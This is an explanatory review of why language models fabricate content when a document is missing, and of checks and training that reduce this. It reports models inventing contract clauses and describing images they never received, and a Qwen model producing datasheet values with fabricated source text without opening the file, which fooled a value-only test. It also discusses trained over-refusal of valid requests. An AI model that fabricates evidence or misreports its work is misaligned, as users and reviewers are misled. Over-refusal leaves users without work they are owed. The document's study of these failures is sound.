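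Yang and colleagues compared Llama with people on news articles to check whether summaries naturally become less precise towards the end. Llama's score fell below 0.6 in the last part, while the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. The study also measured attention, the weight a model places on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary almost four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, while Mistral gave all three about the same. Llama's pattern is consistent with a model relying more on its own text and less on the source, but it is a correlation.

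Better evidence came from having Llama summarise the article in pieces and then merge the results. The gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from about 10 points to 2. But this method shortens both the input and the output at each step, so it doesn't show which one caused the drop.

The scoring method may exaggerate the pattern. It compares each claim with parts of the article one at a time, so a closing sentence that draws on several passages could score badly even if nothing in it is invented. The score also doesn't separate fabrication from misreading. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mistral's results show that the decline doesn't occur in every language model.

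### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Research on models' internal activity shows that some models detect whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into simpler features. They found one feature that was active for names the model could recall facts about and another that was active for names it couldn't. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. The same two features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar athletes, films, songs and cities.

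To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength while the model was running. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Across many questions, though, strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and all the effects were weaker in the larger models.

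*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. Shifting the model's activity in one direction raised refusals to 100% for famous names, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals to 0% for unknown and invented names. Random changes of the same size only made the text incoherent.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues studied were already present in the base model, and post-training seems to have connected them to the new behaviour of declining questions. But recognising a name does not mean that the requested fact is available. A request about "the break clause in my lease" contains only familiar terms, so its wording would not activate a detector for unknown names.

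*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this distinction, finding that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. Models trained to decline when they had recalled little about the subject learned to do so on similar questions, but they declined only about 28% of the time when a wrong answer came with strong recall.

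*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose between answering and abstaining. For the first token of a reply, it took the model's highest score for any token that does not begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score for one that does. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. Across ten open-weight models, the sign of the margin matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

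One of the three test sets left out a document that the question depended on. Across all three sets, the margin ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, and up to 91% on the set with missing documents. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Those in earlier layers favoured answering, while those in later layers favoured abstaining, often too weakly to change the outcome. Amplifying the components that favoured answering almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. Amplifying those that favoured abstaining, even a thousandfold, had little effect on wrongful answers. In these models, then, a fabricated answer often follows too weak a signal that information is missing, and can occur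 even when the input is familiar.

### Noticing what is not there

Models are also surprisingly bad at noticing when part of a document is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 tests, all of which a simple program could solve, use poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

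Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score, 71.2%, with 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code. No model scored above 40% on code. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 14.7%, although it gets a perfect score on finding a planted sentence in a text of the same length. When Fu and colleagues added lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

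The researchers attribute the gap to attention, because the model can attend to the tokens in an added line but a deleted line leaves none. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. The table shows F1 scores without and with this marker.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 | 66.9 → 83.3 |
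| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 | 35.5 → 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 | 40.2 → 62.1 |

The gains are large, but they don't prove that attention is the cause, because a marker also shows the model where each gap is and how many there are, which makes the task easier for any reader. A row of underscores, which marks the same gaps less explicitly, helped less. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

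*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes. The judge can compare an invented symptom with the source, but an omitted symptom leaves no phrase in the note to check. The paper also cites a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

An attachment that never arrives is an extreme omission, and the tenant's request contains no original to compare it with. Software could mark the omission with a line such as "the attached file contains no text". The line that Asadi and colleagues added, "Number of attachments: 1", had the opposite effect. It drew the models' attention to a file rather than to the missing text.

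### Traces of invented images

Asadi and colleagues found that models describe images they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether similar behaviour leaves a trace inside a model when it does receive an image. A model may ignore an X-ray and answer from the question's wording, and its reply would look the same as one based on the X-ray.

They gave open-weight models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled a reply given with the image as mirage-like if its answer matched the one given without the image and used similar wording, and as genuine if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one version produced a mirage-like reply and another a genuine one. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question.

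A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could partly tell the two apart. The main results cover Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. On the separate question sets, a probe that saw one reply at a time was right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that used the difference between the two replies in a pair was right 71% to 97% of the time, but it is less useful in practice because an ordinary request does not come with a matching reply for comparison.

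The labels are also only indirect evidence that a model ignored the image, because the probes detect replies that resemble guesses. A model could read an X-ray correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it, and the method would label that reply a mirage.

The probes worked best on radiology questions that gave few clues in words. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the model answers from patterns in the question and one where it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the models' activity. Similarly, a model asked about a missing lease might answer from what leases usually contain, or it might represent a particular lease as present and "read" from it.

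### Drift and the absent contract

An invented contract clause is hard to explain by drift, because contracts are highly standardised. The hypothetical clause 14.2 may be more typical than the clause in the tenant's actual lease, which could contain a number or condition the parties negotiated.

Drift as the output grows longer doesn't explain clause 14.2 either, because the fabrication can begin in the first sentence of the reply. It could explain how a model then invents a clause 14.3 that agrees with 14.2. Rarity explains why the model can't recall the lease, but not why the answer looks like a standard clause.

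The most plausible form of drift here is an unfamiliar input, since post-training may include few requests with missing attachments, as the argument about scoring incentives suggests. But pretraining text probably includes many emails and forum posts that discuss an attachment that isn't in the text. Someone writes "I've attached my lease", and the next person comments on clause 14. A model that imitates such exchanges would comment on a document it doesn't have, without leaving its training distribution. This is only a possibility, because nobody seems to have measured how common these exchanges are.

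"Falling back on the typical" describes the behaviour better. In simplified form, the probability of an answer depends on two things:

P(answer | request and document) ∝ P(answer | request) × P(document | answer and request)

Suppose the request alone gives sixty days a probability of 50%, thirty days 30% and ninety days 20%. If the lease specifies thirty days, the second factor becomes very small for the other two answers, so thirty is the most probable. Without the lease, the second factor no longer distinguishes between the answers, and sixty remains the most probable. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the formula shows why the invented answer would be the typical one.

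*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found behaviour of this kind in models asked to continue lists about made-up subjects, such as 25 manga drawn by the non-existent artist Haru Tanemura. Pythia base models with fewer than one billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their answers. Larger Pythia models invented over 30%, and none of the models abstained.

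The researchers describe repetition and invention as fallbacks that models use when they lack knowledge, with stronger models favouring invention, the more convincing of the two. Further pretraining and training to follow instructions also generally shifted models towards invention. One exception was Llama 3 70B, which often stopped early or changed the subject. The test encouraged invention by asking for 25 items, and all the models tested are now old, but the result fits the case of the absent lease, where a strong model produces a clause that a lawyer could have drafted instead of the obvious nonsense a weak model would produce.

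The fallback account predicts what a model will write if it answers, but not whether it will answer. The model could also abstain, and the typical reply to a missing attachment could be a request to send it again.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A researcher could compare drift and fallback by varying how typical a contract is and whether the model receives it. Half the contracts would have standard terms, and half would have terms that are clear but unusual, such as a notice period of 73 days. For the withheld contracts, the request would name the type of agreement, either a common one, such as a flat lease, or an obscure one. The two accounts predict different results:

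| Condition | If unfamiliarity is the cause | If the model falls back on the typical |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual terms, contract supplied | More errors, in no particular direction | Errors lean towards the usual terms |
| Common agreement, contract withheld | Few fabrications | Many fabrications, using the usual terms |
| Obscure agreement, contract withheld | Many fabrications | Fabrications borrow terms from common agreements |

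The second row is the most informative. A high rate of invented clauses only for obscure agreements would favour drift as the explanation, which would be hard to defend if the model invented clauses just as readily for an ordinary lease.

Another test would be to have a model write clauses with and without the contract, then use a base model to calculate how probable each clause is as text. If fabrication means leaving the training distribution, the invented clauses should be less probable than those written with the contract. If it means falling back on typical text, they should be at least as probable. The researcher would need to use the same temperature for both sets, because a low temperature makes any output more typical.

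Repeated runs would also help, because under the fallback account the notice period should usually be the most common one, while details with no standard value, such as the landlord's name, should vary from run to run. To test for drift as the output grows, the researcher could ask for the missing clause either at the start of a reply or after several pages of accurate work on another document. Only the drift account predicts more fabrication when the request comes later.

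## Checks and training that reduce fabrication

When the real clause is missing, a model can produce a plausible one from typical text, so the simplest remedy is to make sure the real text is there. Other remedies apply while the model reads or after it has written its report. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and sorts the methods by what they change: the evidence supplied, the token probabilities, the model's internal activity, the finished claims, or the decision to answer. Companies seldom give users the access needed to change the probabilities or the internal activity. A law firm that uses a model through a developer's service can still control the evidence, check the claims, and decide when to let the model decline to answer.

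### Before the model reads anything

An arrival check is a short program that runs after a document is uploaded and before it reaches the model. It extracts the text, counts the pages and characters, and stops the job if the result is empty or implausibly short. A typical page of a contract holds roughly 2,000 to 3,000 characters, so a 12-page lease that yields 40 characters is almost certainly a scan. The program should also reject a template with an unfilled slot, and insert a line such as "page 7 contains no text" wherever a single page is blank. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, models detected missing lines more often when a marker showed where the lines had been.

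The final report should state how much text arrived, for example "12 pages, 31,400 characters". The program must add this line itself, because a model can write that it read 40 pages it never received.

Some systems give the model a tool for opening the file instead of placing the text in its context window, so the program also needs to confirm that the model used the tool. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a system that extracts values from the datasheets of electronic components. They required a fixed answer format to guarantee tidy output. On one server, this setting blocked the token that begins a tool request, so a Qwen model filled in the form without opening any datasheet. It gave the right values with fabricated source text, and a test that compared only the values scored every answer as correct. A person found the problem by reading the log of tool requests.

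Ye and Lin then wrote one rule that flags any answer produced without a request to read the document, and another that flags any answer produced without a search of the text or tables. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions. They also caught all 50 planted faults, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had created each fault by removing the tools that the rules check for.

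A log of requests doesn't record whether the tool returned the right text. In 100 further runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the tools returned either nothing or the contents of a different datasheet. The models answered in only eight runs. All eight answers were wrong, and six of them accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. The low number is encouraging, but it comes from one narrow task.

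Page and character counts have the same weakness, since a file can pass them and still lose something important:

- Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten programs that extract text from Office files and found 12 kinds of visible content that at least one of them drops. Some also ignore number formats, so a budget that Excel displays as $1,000 can reach the model as 1,000,000.
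- Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, asked models to list the requirements that authors had marked in red or with a highlighter in 76 policy documents. The F1 score was 0.69 when the text kept the markings and 0.15 after a popular converter had removed them. Models reading the converted text also listed unmarked requirements four times as often.
- The developers of *RAGAL* (2026), a support system for a government agency, tried a small vision model for reading scanned diagrams. It returned plausible flowchart steps that were not in the image. Tesseract, an older text-recognition program, returned the real labels in no particular order.

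The vision model's output would have passed any character-count check. Showing the user the first few lines of extracted text is a sensible precaution, as is comparing a sample page with the original when the layout affects the meaning.

### Smaller batches and search tools

Once the text has arrived, the program can send the model one document per request. This shortens the input and lets the program check each file separately. Gemini's invented errors in the test by Parekh and colleagues may have come from too much text or from failed links, and this approach guards against both. Ordinary code can then combine the results.

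When a document is very long, the model can search it and read only the relevant passages. Dilmegani tested this approach in HALC-Bench with 204 claims, each about a figure that the named company's transcript never mentions. The model also had transcripts from other companies, which often do discuss such figures. The right response was "not mentioned". Claude Fable 5, searching the file with tools, was right every time. Among the models that read everything in their context windows, GPT-5.5 averaged 98%, Claude Opus 4.8 81% and GPT-5.4 mini 33%. Dilmegani did not run Fable 5 without the tools, so the perfect score could come from the model, the tools or both.

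Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of reading in *You don't need long context*, using the same models on seven tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose by 1 to 31 percentage points when it read selectively. The change for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40. Some of the inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, which may explain part of its largest gains. The tests show that selective reading need not lower accuracy, but they didn't measure whether it reduces fabrication.

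The kind of search may also matter. Many systems look for passages similar in meaning to the question, and this normally returns the closest matches even when the document has no answer. A keyword search of a lease for "pet deposit" can return nothing, which is useful evidence that the lease has no such clause. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared the two kinds of search on 116 questions about past conversations. Keyword search was more accurate for every combination of model and software when the results went straight into the conversation, but similarity search was sometimes more accurate when the model had to fetch the results from a file.

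Models with search tools sometimes answer from the short previews in the results. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested a rule that rejects any answer until the model has opened at least one passage. On questions where GPT-5 mini had previously skipped reading, the rule raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points. Across all questions, the gain was 3 to 9 points. Supplying the same text without making the model open it produced less than half the benefit. Even with the rule, accuracy on the hardest set was only about 37% for questions where the model had previously skipped reading, so opening a passage does not guarantee a supported answer.

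### Permission to say "not stated"

*PhantomFill* changes only the answer format to test the effect of letting models abstain. In one task, models had to describe public reaction to a social media post that showed 12,400 likes but not the text of its replies. They answered in prose, in a form that included "insufficient evidence" as an option, or in a form that required a value.

| Model | Fabricated in prose | Form with a way out | Form requiring a value |
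|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Adding one option to the form stopped GPT-5.5 from fabricating. Haiku's 0% in the last column is less useful, because Haiku broke the required format in all 40 trials. The open-weight models mostly did not use the option. A team therefore has to test whether its own model uses the option before relying on it.

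Written instructions were less reliable than the form. Telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%, but made no difference for four of six models when the form required a value. The test of instructions used only ten trials per model, but that is enough to show a shift from one extreme to the other.

Dilmegani also describes a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* that tested models on 300 clinical cases, each containing one false detail. Instructing the models to use only validated information and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

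*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tested prompts that mention missing information on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. Stronger hints raised abstention mainly on the unsolvable problems, so they did not simply make models refuse more of everything. It is uncertain whether the same holds for long contracts, because deciding that a clause is absent means searching the whole text.

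### Quotations before analysis

In quote-first prompting, the model copies out the relevant passages before it analyses them. For the tenant's question, it would first return every sentence in the lease about ending the tenancy, with page numbers, and then answer using only those sentences. If it finds none, the program can stop there. Quoting first puts the lease's wording close to the answer, where it should influence the answer more strongly, and lets the program check the quotes against the lease.

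There is little controlled evidence that the order itself reduces fabrication, and a model asked for a quotation can invent one. Among other failures, *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests for cases where a model is given a false claim and a named authority, endorses the claim, and supplies a sentence that is not in the document.

The form of the request appears to affect how often models fabricate text. In *SEER* (2025), models had to find the words in a text that expressed an emotion. When asked to retrieve the words, the three worst small models returned text that wasn't in the source 12% to 16% of the time. Models asked to highlight the words did this 5% of the time or less. They may not have been the same models, so the wording of the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

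Models also differ in how often they quote exactly when asked for someone's own words. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) compared the quotations in ten outputs per system with the interview transcripts. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted verbatim 95% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%. The instruction asked for concerns in the parent's own words but did not state, as a prompt should, that each quotation had to be exact.

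A stricter design prevents the model from writing the quotation. The program numbers every sentence in the lease, the model returns only the numbers of the sentences to quote, and the program copies the text. Similarly, in *RAGAL*, a program copies each database command from a past support ticket, the model writes only the explanation around it, and a filter deletes any command the model adds. The copied text is certain to be real, although the model can still choose the wrong passage.

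### The verbatim check

When the model does write quotations, a program can search for each one in the source. This needs no second model, which might share the first one's mistakes. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Normalise both texts.** Convert curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones, rejoin words split across lines, reduce every run of spaces to one, and ignore capital letters and punctuation. Keep decimal points, or 1.5 will become 15.
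2. **Split the quotation at any ellipsis.** Each part must appear in the source, in the same order.
3. **Search the named document for an exact match.** If there is one, record the page and mark the quotation "found".
4. **Otherwise, search for a near match.** Compare the quotation with every stretch of similar length in the document, and count the words that someone would have to add, remove or replace to make the two identical. Similarity is 1 − (changes / words in the quotation). If the best score is at least 0.8, mark the quotation "altered" and show both versions.
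5. **Flag everything else as "not found".**

The threshold of 0.8 is a starting point that a team should adjust on its own documents. Normalisation prevents many false alarms. In the study of parent interviews, ignoring differences in punctuation raised GPT-5.4's share of verbatim quotations from 47% to 59%, so without that step about one quotation in eight would have been wrongly flagged.

A quotation that nearly matches the source should never pass a check. Suppose a lease reads "The tenant may end this agreement by giving the landlord not less than sixty days' written notice", and the model's quotation has "thirty" in place of "sixty". Only one of the 17 words differs, so the similarity is 94%, but the error changes when the tenant can leave. Measures of similarity in meaning carry the same risk. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference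 Optimization* (2026) accepts a quotation if it matches exactly or scores at least 0.9 on such a measure, which could let a changed number through.

Checks still need to accept near matches because text recognition makes mistakes. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, first required an exact match between the medicine a small model named and the text recognised from a photograph. This rejected correct names that the recognition software had misspelt. In a test with 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, the revised rules cut unsafe suggestions from 45 to 1 and removed no correct medicine. But the system found only 8% of the medicines, so the rules had few correct suggestions to remove by mistake.

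Another of Jayaraman's rules replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers found near the medicine's name. This rule caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines, often by taking a number from a neighbouring prescription line. A checking program should therefore show discrepancies to a person instead of correcting them automatically.

To see what the check can and cannot do, suppose a report on contracts contains 200 quotations. 176 are accurate and relevant, 10 are invented, 6 have altered wording, and 8 are quoted accurately but do not support the claims attached to them.

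| Quotations | Number | Exact match | Near match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and relevant | 176 | Yes | Not needed | Passed |
| Invented | 10 | No | No | Flagged "not found" |
| Altered | 6 | No | Yes | Flagged "altered" |
| Real but misapplied | 8 | Yes | Not needed | Passed |

The program flags 16 of the 24 faulty quotations. If a reviewer removes those 16, the share of faulty quotations falls from 12% to 4.3% (8 of 184), and the remaining eight are all misapplied. The example assumes clean text. If scanning errors affected five accurate quotations, the reviewer would have 11 "altered" cases to compare instead of six.

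The program must search the document that the user intended. When Ye and Lin's tools returned the wrong datasheet, the runs produced 11 quotations. None of them appeared in the intended datasheet, so a check against it would have flagged them all. Two were exact copies from the wrong datasheet and would have passed a check against that one.

The program must also report when it can't find a quotation. In the version of Ye and Lin's system that engineers use, the checking step raises a flag if the search crashes, but not if the search runs normally and doesn't find the quotation.

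### Misapplied quotations and human review

The eight misapplied quotations are a realistic problem. *CiteVQA* (2026) asked models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs and found that the models often gave the right answer but pointed to the wrong evidence. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. The system can't invent text, but its best version had an F1 score of only 53.6% against the words that human experts had selected.

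A second model can help find these errors if its instructions are specific. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models that check legal citations. Some had accepted a page just because it was on the right topic. A revised prompt told the models to check whether that specific page supported the claim, and included an example of a related but wrong page from the same case. With this prompt, the share of bad citations the models caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on one collection and by 6 to 36 on another. Stricter instructions can also lead a model to reject good citations, so a person still has to decide the disputed cases.

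Human reviewers also make mistakes, including court staff as well as lawyers like those in *Pennantia* and *Leiske*. Dilmegani describes an order that Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued in July 2025, which misnamed parties and cited a nonexistent case after a law clerk had used Perplexity to draft it. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of draft orders and printed copies of every cited case.

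Such incidents don't show how often reviewers miss fabrications, and the overlooked inconsistencies that Lovering and colleagues found in research papers are only indirect evidence. An organisation can measure how often its own reviewers miss errors by planting some. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted misapplied quotations, the best estimate is that the reviewer misses 30% of them, although with only ten the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 60%.

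The verbatim check lets reviewers concentrate on meaning. The screen should show each claim beside the quotation and the surrounding paragraph, without the model's explanation, which might persuade the reviewer to accept the claim. Checking only a sample is risky. A reviewer who reads 30 of the 184 quotations that passed has a 77% chance of seeing at least one of the eight misapplied ones, but will see only 1.3 of them on average.

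### Training a model to decline

All these checks work around a model's tendency to answer, but a developer can also try to change that tendency. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid what Asadi and colleagues call a mirage, which is describing an image the model has not received.

They trace the problem to ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting the answer to a question about an image. If the wording of the question already gives most of the answer away, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it. The extra loss from ignoring the image equals the information that the image adds once the question is known:

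extra loss = *H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

Here *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. When the two quantities are close, training barely distinguishes reading from guessing. Ordinary training also has no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle such cases.

The October 2026 method has two stages. In the contrast stage, the model receives a question with five candidate images or sets of images, one of them correct, and training raises the score of the correct one relative to the others:

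loss = −log [ exp(*s*₀) / (exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₄)) ]

The correct image has score *s*₀. A model that ignores the images gives all five the same score, and its loss stays at log 5 (about 1.61). To reduce the loss, the model has to match the image to the question. This stage adjusts only the component that passes image information to the language model.

The refusal stage turns 3,000 training questions into 12,000 examples by pairing each question with four images in turn: its own, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. The model learns to answer only when the image is the right one and to explain the problem in the other three cases.

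Ahmed and colleagues tested ten base models in 15 combinations of model and seed (the random starting point for training). On 1,000 new questions, the share of invalid images that the models treated as valid evidence fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The next table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four seeds.

| Image supplied | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Answered as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
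| Unrelated | Answered as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Answered as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method nearly eliminated errors with black images but was much less successful with wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. People also found those cases hard, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. The automatic judge tended to overcount mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

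Further experiments on one model showed that training on invalid images accounted for most of the improvement. Training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. When the training also included refusals to unanswerable questions about valid images, the rate was 77%. Training on all four kinds of image reduced it to 6%, even without the contrast stage. A version trained with both stages had the same 6% rate in a comparable test but refused more valid images, so the contrast stage may add little for this model.

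Simply instructing the model to abstain, without any training, also worked well. It lowered the mirage rate to 7%, but the model then declined 38% of valid images, compared with 29% for the trained version. Training therefore gave a better trade-off, but it requires access to the model's weights.

### What would have to hold for text documents

Ahmed and colleagues tested their method on images, including images of documents, but not on text files. It could stop a model from inventing clause 14.2 only if several conditions held.

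The training data would need to pair the same question about a lease with the right lease, an empty file, another tenant's lease and an unrelated document. These examples are easy to produce. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a program that deletes a sentence containing a number from a problem, then asks a model whether the problem can still be solved. If it can't, the sentence was essential, and the incomplete problem can be used to teach a model to report the gap. The same approach could remove the notice clause from a lease.

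The model would also need some sign that the text is missing. A black image still gives it something to process, but the only trace of a forgotten attachment may be the user's words. The software could add a line saying that the file is empty, but training should also include requests without that line, because real systems fail both with and without such a notice.

A model can detect that it has received the wrong document only if the request or filename includes a detail that reveals the mismatch, such as a name, an address or a date. Nearly every lease has a notice clause, so a model that receives another tenant's lease can answer "How much notice must I give?" with nothing to indicate the mistake. Wrong images of the same kind were the hardest case for the trained models, so wrong leases would probably be harder to detect than empty files.

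Finally, the model would have to keep answering valid questions about long and unusual contracts. Training on short files might teach it to decline to answer whenever the relevant clause is hard to find.

Other training methods reward a model for using the evidence. *EvidenceRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward diagnoses that were consistent with the evidence. This nearly doubled the share of a small Llama model's diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence, to 61%. Ordinary training on example answers also produced more correct diagnoses, but many of the additional ones were lucky guesses that the cited evidence did not support.

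### The cost of refusing too often

Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers make abstention worthwhile, but a refusal doesn't help a user who supplied the right document. The size of this drawback varied widely in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. After one training run, InternVL3-8B's mirages fell to 2.9% of invalid images, but the model declined 44% of valid ones, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%.

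Because most files arrive intact, training can add more refusals of valid requests than it prevents fabrications. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 requests and 10 of the files are blank. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about 7 fabricated answers but add about 121 refusals of valid requests, or roughly 16 for each fabrication prevented. The error rates for contracts could be very different, but valid files would still far outnumber blank ones.

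Users who often see needless refusals may learn to dismiss them, or rephrase the request until the model answers. A developer can adjust the balance between needless refusals and mirages after training. In one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, making the first word of a refusal less likely cut wrongful refusals from 29% to 10%, while the mirage rate rose from 6% to 10%.

Checking each file's character count on arrival would stop the ten blank files without affecting the other 990 requests. Trained refusals are more useful for problems this check can't detect, such as a missing page or another tenant's lease, so a firm should weigh their drawbacks against their benefits in those cases.
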